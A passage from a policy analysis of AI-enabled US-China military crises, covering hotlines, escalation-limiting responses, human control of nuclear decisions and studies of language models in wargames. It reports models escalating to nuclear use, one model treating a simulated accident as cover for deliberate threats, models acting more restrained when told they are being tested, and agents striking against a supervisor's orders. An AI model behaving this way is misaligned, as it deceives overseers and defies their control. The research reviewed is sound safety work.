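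It is also unclear whether officials held the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share their practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The presidents did discuss AI, and Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent also reported a pledge to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But Xiong mentions no separate session on AI, only an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in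 Miami (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

With two tracks, confusion over which one to use could delay notice of an incident. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ferry, Chinese officials might expect a call from the Pentagon while American officials were still debating whether to use the AI channel. The governments could address this by adding a sentence to the military memorandum stating that it covers incidents involving AI-enabled systems and that whichever office receives a notice passes it to the other at once.

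### Whether channels need trust

If Xiao is right that the two countries must first rebuild basic trust, a hotline will probably fail in a crisis. The balloon call supports her view, and so does what happened in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing. Even a long habit of regular calls does not guarantee an answer. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls in April 2023.

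But enemies have often used such channels successfully. Washington and Moscow opened theirs less than a year after coming close to nuclear war. In April 2017 American officers used a line set up for the war in Syria to warn Russian forces before a missile strike on a Syrian air base where Russians were stationed. The day after the Reaper collision in March 2023, the American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone, although the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, India and Pakistan used the hotline between their directors-general of military operations to agree a ceasefire that began within about 90 minutes.

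In each of these cases, both governments wanted something from the conversation, such as keeping their own soldiers alive or ending a battle. Hass and Edelman give much the same explanation for why the US-China Track II talks survived. China's refusal to talk in 2023 also fits, because Beijing apparently saw more value in showing its anger than in hearing Austin's explanation.

A government that distrusts the sender may still doubt the message. In 1962 Soviet officials privately and falsely assured Washington that they were not placing offensive missiles in Cuba. Governments that distrust each other will therefore benefit more from statements they can check, such as a promise that every drone of the same type will land within 20 minutes.

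The evidence on hotlines is limited, consisting mostly of histories and case studies. A statistical test would be difficult because states tend to set up hotlines with the rivals they most expect to clash with, so a simple comparison could make hotlines appear to cause crises. Successful calls may also stay secret, and a famous success such as the message of 1967 may have changed less than it appears to have.

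Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, call for regular contact before an emergency. Routine test messages would be a simple way to begin. Duty officers on both sides could exchange one every day in the format they would use for a real incident. A government that wanted to break off contact would then have to stop a working routine, not just decline a call. If either side stopped replying, the other would at least find out before it needed to explain an accident.

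## Choosing a military response that does not widen the conflict

Even if an explanation arrives within the hour, the injured government must decide what its forces should do while it checks that explanation. Most of its options in the first day kill nobody, but a nervous rival may still mistake them for preparations for war.

### Five kinds of response short of force

RSIS recommends that crisis procedures, rules of engagement and alliance consultations distinguish internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible military movements, public signals and alliance commitments. AI can speed up detection, the commentary argues, but judging a rival's intentions is harder to hurry. Leaders also need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on an interpretation, so they may act before they understand what happened. It suggests four questions to ask first:

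- Can others see the response?
- Can the government reverse it if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are difficult to undo?
- Does it narrow future options before the government is confident about what events mean?

In a hypothetical incident, a swarm of 40 drones sinks a patrol boat and kills 18 sailors. The swarm's owner blames a software fault. The boat's government has a powerful ally and cannot yet tell whether this is true. The answers below are illustrative.

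| Response | Example | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal alert | Recall staff to headquarters | No | Within minutes | No | No |
| Reversible readiness | Fuel aircraft but keep them at their bases | Perhaps to satellites | Within hours | No | Very little |
| Visible movement | Send two destroyers to the wreck | Yes | Yes, but turning back may look weak | Some | Somewhat |
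| Public signal | The president calls the sinking an act of war | Yes | Hardly | Yes, to voters | Yes |
| Alliance commitment | The ally promises to join any retaliation | Usually | Only at a cost to the alliance | Yes | Yes |

The category is only a rough guide to the risk. A president who says that investigators will report on Friday has sent a public signal but promised very little. A secret promise to an ally may be binding even though no rival can see it. The boat's government could safely order the first two responses at once. It could also send coastguard vessels to look for survivors, since they would search at least as well as destroyers and look less threatening.

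Measures that an attacker cannot see do nothing to deter a second attack. RSIS accepts that delay may be too dangerous in some crises. If a second swarm is already at sea, for example, the government has good reason to put its air defences on visible alert.

Putting forces on higher alert can also lead directly to civilian deaths. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit on high alert shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. AI played no known part, but the case shows why a government that puts air defences on alert should close the airspace to civilian flights at the same time.

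### Rules for meeting an uncrewed system

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where and against whom a military may use force. American standing rules, for example, let a commander defend a unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force.

Hostile intent is hard to judge in an uncrewed system. A drone flying straight at a ship may be attacking, or it may have lost its radio link and be following a programmed route home. Rules of engagement also have to settle how much force a captain may use to protect a drone, since sinking a crewed boat to save one would kill people to prevent a loss of equipment.

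A navy could answer such questions before its ships meet a rival's drones. The rules below are invented.

| Situation | What the captain may do without asking |
|---|---|
| A drone follows the ship at a distance | Record it and contact its owner |
| A drone approaches fast and ignores warnings | Turn away, then shoot the drone down if it keeps coming |
| Drones fire on the ship | Shoot down every drone taking part |
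| A crewed vessel nearby appears to control the drones | Fire on the vessel only if it is itself attacking |

These rules let captains protect their crews immediately, but headquarters still makes most decisions to kill people. They are less useful against an attacker who controls drones from a crewed ship, because the captain can keep shooting down drones without stopping the attacker. The rules leave out jamming because a drone that loses contact may do something worse than follow the ship.

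Governments can also require more senior approval during a crisis, so that a decision a captain would normally make needs an admiral or a minister. The Cuban missile crisis shows why this matters. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. American officials had planned to attack the missile battery responsible if this happened, but President Kennedy held back. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

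Nobody can know what an American strike would have led to. But Kennedy could decide against one only because it needed his approval. Khrushchev's officers had fired without asking, so he had no chance to stop them. Requiring higher approval slows a response, and the link to headquarters may fail, so the rules should exempt immediate self-defence. They should also cover what happens if nobody answers a request for approval, and for retaliation the safer default is to treat no answer as a refusal.

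### Pauses, distance and protected targets

Two governments can agree to stop a particular activity for a fixed period while investigators work. If a patrol boat has been sunk, for example, they might keep armed drones at least 100 kilometres from the wreck for 48 hours. The agreement needs a start time, a map, a list of the systems it covers and a way to report breaches.

Unclear terms can lead to disputes over a pause in fighting, as happened in the war in Ukraine. After Presidents Trump and Putin spoke in March 2025, the White House announced a ceasefire covering "energy and infrastructure", while the Kremlin described a 30-day halt to strikes on energy infrastructure only. Russia and Ukraine soon accused each other of violations. A prepared template could have removed the disagreement about whether a railway bridge was off limits, though it would not have made either side want peace.

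Separating forces gives both sides more time. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 40 kilometres in 16 minutes and 100 kilometres in 40 minutes. The longer warning might be enough for a duty officer to ask the drone's owner what it is doing.

India and China have used both distance and limits on weapons along their disputed border. Under a 1996 agreement, neither side may open fire within two kilometres of the line that separates them. In June 2020 their soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones but no guns, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died. The two armies later pulled back at several points and left buffer zones between them, but critics in India complained that Indian troops could no longer patrol land they had patrolled before. A rival that expects the other side to withdraw after every incident may provoke incidents in order to gain ground,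 so it helps to give the buffer an expiry date and state that it does not affect either side's claims.

If a government uses force, its choice of target largely determines how many civilians suffer. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, though with exceptions, and the United States has not ratified it. Rivals can also agree on their own limits on targets. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes.

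A similar list for an AI-powered military crisis could include water-treatment works and the power stations that supply hospitals. The boat's government might then strike an empty drone launch site at night and spare the port that also receives the region's food. Exchanging such a list carries some risk, because an enemy learns which losses would hurt most, but the locations of large power stations are rarely secret.

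Attacking a rival's warning and command systems could also widen the conflict. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* cautions that an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's military networks might blind it and trigger an automated launch system like the Soviet Union's "dead hand". Armed forces will be tempted to attack these networks because disabling the one that directs a drone swarm may be the quickest way to stop the swarm. Planners therefore need to know in advance which networks serve both the drones and the nuclear forces.

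### How people respond to machines in wargames

Researchers have used wargames to study whether uncrewed and AI-enabled systems make leaders more or less likely to escalate. The games differ in what they test, and most have few players.

In Lin-Greenberg's experiment, all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The experiment was small, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would have had only a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the crewed group.

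A real decision in June 2019 followed the same pattern. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off retaliatory strikes shortly before they were due. He said he had been told to expect about 150 deaths, and that this would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

This evidence is only moderately reassuring about AI-enabled military crises. Lin-Greenberg studied governments that had lost a machine. In the invented incident, a machine has killed 18 sailors, so the boat's government is in a position closer to that of the teams that lost a crew. His games suggest that leaders show restraint when one drone shoots down another, but they do not show whether leaders are more forgiving when a drone, rather than a person, has done the killing.

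*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which both sides had autonomous weapons. The game was set in a future confrontation in Asia involving the United States, its allies and China. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, which is risky because a system switched to automatic as a signal can still fire. The report suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. As a single exploratory game, it shows one way escalation could happen, but not how often it would, or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed forces alone.

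The CSIS study had a more formal design. In early 2023 its researchers ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group received an estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities and the other was told they were unknown.

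The crisis had three rounds.

1. Players chose three responses from a menu of 24, split evenly among diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures.
2. Purple State struck the ally's airfield and naval base, reportedly killing up to 20 of the ally's personnel and four Green State advisers. Players recommended a military response and chose which part of Purple State's military network to target.
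3. Purple State attacked Green State's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

In the first round, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. No player relied on military measures alone. Both groups favoured diplomacy and more surveillance of the region, and the group that did not know its rival's capabilities made more diplomatic approaches. Some players worried that Purple State's AI-assisted warning systems could not tell extra surveillance flights from preparations for an attack. RSIS raises much the same concern about precautions.

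CSIS takes the result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the game's design doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it compared known with unknown AI capabilities, not a rival with AI and one without. With only about 15 players in each group, a statistical test would also usually miss even a rise from 50 to 80 per cent in the share choosing a military measure. The game also excluded the possibility of an AI system malfunctioning and setting off a crisis.

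CSIS is less optimistic about what happens after fighting starts, concluding that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms then make escalation more likely. If that is right, exchanging basic information about where each side uses AI would be most valuable before the fighting, when governments are also most able to arrange it.

In a larger game from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, teams made up of 214 national security experts faced a fictional US-China crisis over Taiwan in which American forces had AI-enabled defences. The researchers compared the teams' choices with those of AI models given the same crisis. That comparison cannot show whether the teams would have behaved differently if the defences had not used AI.

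None of these players faced real deaths, angry voters or the loss of their jobs, so the games are more useful for finding weak points in a plan than for predicting what a president will do. For example, naval leaders who have read the RAND study could forbid commanders from using automatic firing modes as a signal.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

The worst outcome of a badly chosen response is nuclear war. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never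 made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The American readout adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout leaves this out. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs a few hours later, includes almost the same commitment. The two governments therefore agreed on more than a comparison of the main readouts suggests.

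The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the final decision to use them. It does not address software that detects an attack, recommends targets or estimates how long a president has to respond, so a leader could personally make the decision based on a false warning that no person had checked. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Lima statement also has no means of verification, and neither readout defines "human control".

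Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding between Trump and Xi, reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The report by AsiaOne quotes him giving three versions of it in one television interview:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes;
- it should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

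The first version would cover a single drone firing on a ferry, but the other two probably would not. Even the broadest version does not specify when a person must be involved. If an officer launched the swarm an hour before it sank the patrol boat, the swarm's owner could say that a human had been involved, even though nobody had approved the attack on that boat.

The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's wording, an American commander would be unwise to assume that a Chinese officer has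 approved whatever a Chinese drone does.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration sets out no timetable and, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, no steps for managing those risks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

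The three presidents also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association notes that the five recognised nuclear powers had said the same in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Talks may also be hard to sustain. The United States and China last held talks on limiting nuclear arms in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

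The new dialogue would still be a good place for the three governments to extend the Lima sentence to warning systems. They could promise, for instance, that an officer will compare any AI-generated warning with separate sensor data before it reaches a president. None of them could verify that the others were keeping this promise, but each would have a reason to keep it, since a false alarm endangers the country that believes it.

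### Whether restraint invites another attack

Many officials and officers will object that a government that does not hit back encourages its enemies. South Korea's experience in 2010 supports this view. In March a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors, and international investigators blamed North Korea. Seoul cut most trade with the North but did not retaliate militarily. In November North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korea then gave its commanders more freedom to return fire.

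The sequence doesn't prove that restraint caused the shelling. North Korea had other possible motives, including a leadership succession and South Korean firing exercises in disputed waters, and nobody can test what a strike in March would have done. The CSIS game can't settle the question either, because its script had Purple State escalate whatever the players did.

The objection is also much weaker if the incident was an accident. Retaliation cannot deter a software fault, although it may persuade the owner to test its weapons more carefully. For a deliberate attack, the case for retaliation depends on how many lives deterrence would save and how likely retaliation is to start a war. Suppose retaliation cuts the chance of another attack from 30 to 10 per cent, and such an attack would kill 50 people. Deterrence then saves ten lives on average. If a war would kill 10,000 people, retaliation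 kills more people than it saves, on average, once it raises the chance of war by more than 0.1 percentage points. If a reputation for retaliating saved ten times as many lives over the years, the limit would still be only 1 percentage point.

These figures are invented, and a government that believes restraint will itself lead to war would reach a different answer. But they show that deterring small attacks justifies only a very small risk of a large war. The answer depends most on how much retaliation adds to that risk, which is also what leaders in a crisis are least able to estimate.

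Restraint can also put the attacker at a disadvantage. The boat's government could tell the swarm's owner that it will hold fire for 72 hours if every drone of that type stays on the ground, the owner hands over the flight logs and the families receive compensation. An owner planning a second attack would have to either ground the drones it needs or refuse and cast doubt on its own excuse. The government would do better to send these terms privately, because a public deadline would put its own leaders under pressure to strike if the logs arrived a day late.

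## Using AI advice while the crisis is under way

Officials with 72 hours to decide their government's next move have to read hundreds of reports, many in a foreign language, and compare untried options. Some will want to ask a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Armed forces are already building such models into their planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses them to draft operational plans for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The case for giving models work that staff can check is reasonable, and much stronger than the case for asking them whether to use force.

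### Which jobs to give a model

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, distinguish three levels at which AI can contribute to a decision to use force. At the low level it spots a vehicle in an image, at the medium level it finds patterns in an enemy's movements, and at the high level it sets out scenarios and may recommend a course of action. Anyone can correct a low-level mistake by looking at the image again, but bad high-level advice is almost impossible to prove wrong because nobody can know what would have happened if leaders had rejected it. Staff therefore get little chance to learn when to distrust the model.

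The table applies this test to jobs that a crisis staff might hand over. The judgements are illustrative.

| Task | How staff can check the result | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a rival's message | A linguist reads the key sentences | Turn an apology into a threat |
| Summarise incoming reports | Open some of the originals | Hide a warning |
| Track reports of civilian harm | Compare entries with hospitals and aid groups | Send help to the wrong district |
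| List possible responses | Officials add what is missing | Leave out the best option |
| Recommend whether to strike | Hardly at all | Start a war |

Low-level jobs can still go badly wrong because models invent facts and leave things out, but a linguist can check a one-page message in minutes. The experiments below all concern the last two rows, so the case for using AI in the first three rests on how easy its work is to check, not on trials in a crisis.

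### How models have behaved in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each game, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each model in each of three scenarios.

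Every model escalated at the start, and none had de-escalated significantly by the end. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average daily escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while the version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them for about 7 per cent of its actions. Safety training evidently made a large difference even during escalation.

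In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o a Taiwan crisis that human experts had played in a Hoover Institution game. In the crisis, an American AI weapon misfires and causes casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each set-up. The newer models were no closer to the experts. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose the action about as often as the human teams did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. When the researchers had a model write out a debate among advisers, the advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the result.

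Drinkall ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and looked at which targets they chose. All three ordered strikes on civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. The average simulated casualty value of the models' actions also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These models are all obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence about the models a ministry would use today. More recent tests cover later models, though even newer ones have since come out. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, over 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

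Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory choice the models made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 7 per cent of all choices.

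These games resemble an AI-enabled military crisis in that the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player that it was an accident. Some models reasoned that they could exploit the rival's ignorance. In several games, Claude noted that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats. An official who followed such reasoning after a real malfunction would lose the best chance of calming the other side, which is to explain the accident at once.

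The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put single questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

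The models' answers were also inconsistent. The researchers put each question to each model five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same advice again.

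### Can better instructions make a model more cautious?

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). Elbaum and Panter reran the 14-day game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tested two kinds of change that need no technical skill: lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to an instruction of about 1,800 words. They ran each version ten times, using only the scenario that begins without a conflict.

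| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Model first writes how to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

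Instructing the model to write about de-escalation before acting took little effort, but it more than halved the escalation score and reduced nuclear attacks from roughly six across the ten games to none. Giving the model expert knowledge hardly helped. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

That conclusion goes further than ten games with one small model can support. If the true chance of a nuclear attack were one in four per game, about 6 per cent of ten-game runs would still contain no nuclear attack. The researchers chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the models of 2023. But its starting score of 6.37 is below the 9.78 that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in the same scenario, so the test may have been easier than they intended. The scores also don't measure whether a country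 achieved its aims, so a model that always gave in would score very well.

Lowering a model's temperature makes its advice more consistent, but if the model already recommends a hawkish option most of the time, it will recommend that option even more often. If a model gives an option the probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the probability is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model recommends a blockade 40 per cent of the time and talks 60 per cent. The blockade's share falls to 31 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and to 2 per cent at 0.1. If the blockade starts at 60 per cent instead, its share rises to 69 and 98 per cent.

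#### What happens under pressure

A crisis staff needs the improvement to last when things get worse, but several signs suggest it would shrink. In Elbaum and Panter's games, the de-escalation instruction cut the average score by 57 per cent but the final day's score by only 42 per cent. Scores climbed over the 14 days in every version they tracked.

Payne's games had no such instruction, but they show how a deadline can change a model's behaviour. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and was so restrained that it lost all four of its matches against other models. It used them in all eight of its games with a time limit. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have judged it safe.

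Wording that raises the stakes has a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. No model's share fell significantly.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed the language instead. The model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that leaders expected to win. Touchent varied how badly the country needed the strike and ran each version 30 times. The table gives the share of runs in which two Claude models launched.

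| Position | Sonnet 4.6, English | Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Opus 4.6, English | Opus 4.6, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Certain to lose without a strike | 97% | 90% | 90% | 43% |

Sonnet was far more cautious in Japanese, but the language made almost no difference once a strike was the only way to win. Opus remained somewhat more cautious in Japanese even then. Five of the nine models Touchent tested, including GPT-5.2, launched a strike in most runs regardless of language.

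Touchent also found that one instruction backfired, as telling Sonnet that it had to think and write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate in the winning position from 40 to 93 per cent. Elbaum and Panter also had a model write out its thinking, but they told it to think about de-escalation. Telling a model to reason carefully without specifying the subject may just produce a more thorough argument for winning.

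#### What a calmer answer leaves out

An instruction can lower a model's stated willingness to start a war without making it give more weight to the people at risk. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Each question gave a high or low value for the chance of success, public support, civilian victims, military victims and cost. For half of the 12,800 ratings, the prompt included an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

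That sentence cut the average rating from 21 to 7, and every model's rating fell. The ratings fell mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian victims did not clearly rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average dropped from 27 to almost zero, so it gave nearly the same answer however many civilians would die. Such a model will not start a war, but it also cannot help an official choose the less harmful of two plans. The result is also a warning for buyers, because a model that detects that it is being tested may appear more restrained than it will be in use.

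Giving a model goals can undercut a call for restraint. In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when it was given the American president's priorities, which were to protect US personnel, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, in that order. Models also do not always obey. Fujimoto and Benz cite 2025 work by Xu and colleagues on 12 models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation, in which simulated agents launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem.

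#### The form of the question

GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's board game, but Jensen and colleagues found that it almost never chose to use nuclear weapons. The board game offered victory at no risk, while Jensen and colleagues' questions described realistic crises and left room for doubt. How staff describe a crisis can therefore matter more than which model they buy.

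Language models seem to answer more consistently when the question is narrower. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had five models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 generation answer in their own words. Their answers varied far more than rephrasing could explain, but they varied less when the question was about a specific incident than when it described the crisis as a whole.

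Staff who ask a model to choose from a fixed list of options may never see a conditional offer that would have ended the crisis. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models picked it in 19 per cent of answers on escalation. The alternatives the models proposed were mostly combinations of the listed options, or one of those options with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

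Together, the experiments suggest that a specific instruction to consider de-escalation is worth adding, since it takes almost no effort and probably helps. However, they provide no evidence that it is reliable when leaders are losing and short of time.

### The people who read the advice

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or letting the system make a decision it should not make. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested for overreliance in 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

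Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of the easier trials, although they could have checked it against the picture. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that military education helps. Another possible explanation is skill. The cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice questions right and the public 52 per cent, so the cadets had better reason to trust themselves. If skill is the explanation, the result may not carry over to a nuclear crisis, which nobody can practise with known right answers.

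The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, although the researchers had decided at random whether its advice was right. A good record can also make people complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was nearly always accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be as deadly as trusting its wrong advice. By their account, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew rejected its output. Training people simply to distrust machines would therefore be a poor remedy.

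Checking a plan also takes longer than generating one. Suppose a model takes one minute to draft a plan containing 40 factual claims, and an officer needs three minutes to trace each claim. A full check would take one officer two hours, or four officers half an hour. If the minister wants the plan in ten minutes, four officers can verify about 13 claims. In the West Point study, people accepted wrong advice that they could have checked in a few seconds, though the study does not isolate the effect of haste because everyone worked under time pressure.

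Two rivals might also consult the same model. The Belfer Center notes that smaller states can license commercial models instead of building their own. There is little evidence on what would happen if rivals did share a model. When Payne had each model play itself, two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and their game ended by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, so chance or the scenario could account for the difference.

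Two sides using the same model would not necessarily get similar advice. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, the eight models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 20 per cent of answers when advising Pakistan. India was among the three states with the lowest rates, and the United States had the lowest, at 10 per cent. The researchers caution that this may partly reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use. But if both governments relied on the same model, it could push one towards threats while leading the other to expect restraint.

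### The case for asking anyway

Tired officials forget things, settle early on one plan and stop thinking about people they cannot see. A model can search thousands of pages for an old agreement or a hospital's coordinates without getting tired. Elbaum and Panter also point out that planners can run many more simulations with models than with people.

The evidence that models widen the range of options is mixed. Models proposed conditional offers when the menu allowed it, but Payne's models never used any of the eight concessions available to them. A human adviser who ruled out every concession would be of limited use in a negotiation.

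There is slightly better evidence for reminders about civilians. In Touchent's English runs with Sonnet in the winning position, the model launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms, compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The moral terms may accompany restraint without causing it, and the sample is tiny. But Chupilkin's models did rate a war lower when told that many civilians would die, so it probably makes sense to include estimates of civilian deaths in every question. The Belfer Center also describes software that looks for people passing through a target area, or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and pauses an attack if it finds any.

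### Checks for a crisis staff

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts remedies for overreliance into two main kinds: making users consider the evidence for themselves and showing how certain the model is. The first four checks below belong to these kinds, and the rest follow from the experiments.

- **Decide first.** Each official writes down a judgement and the reasons for it before reading the model's answer.
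- **Ask for objections.** "What would make this plan fail, and who would be hurt?" is a safer question than "Should we strike?"
- **Trace the facts.** Staff delete any claim that they cannot find in an original report. If there is no time to check a claim, it does not go to the minister.
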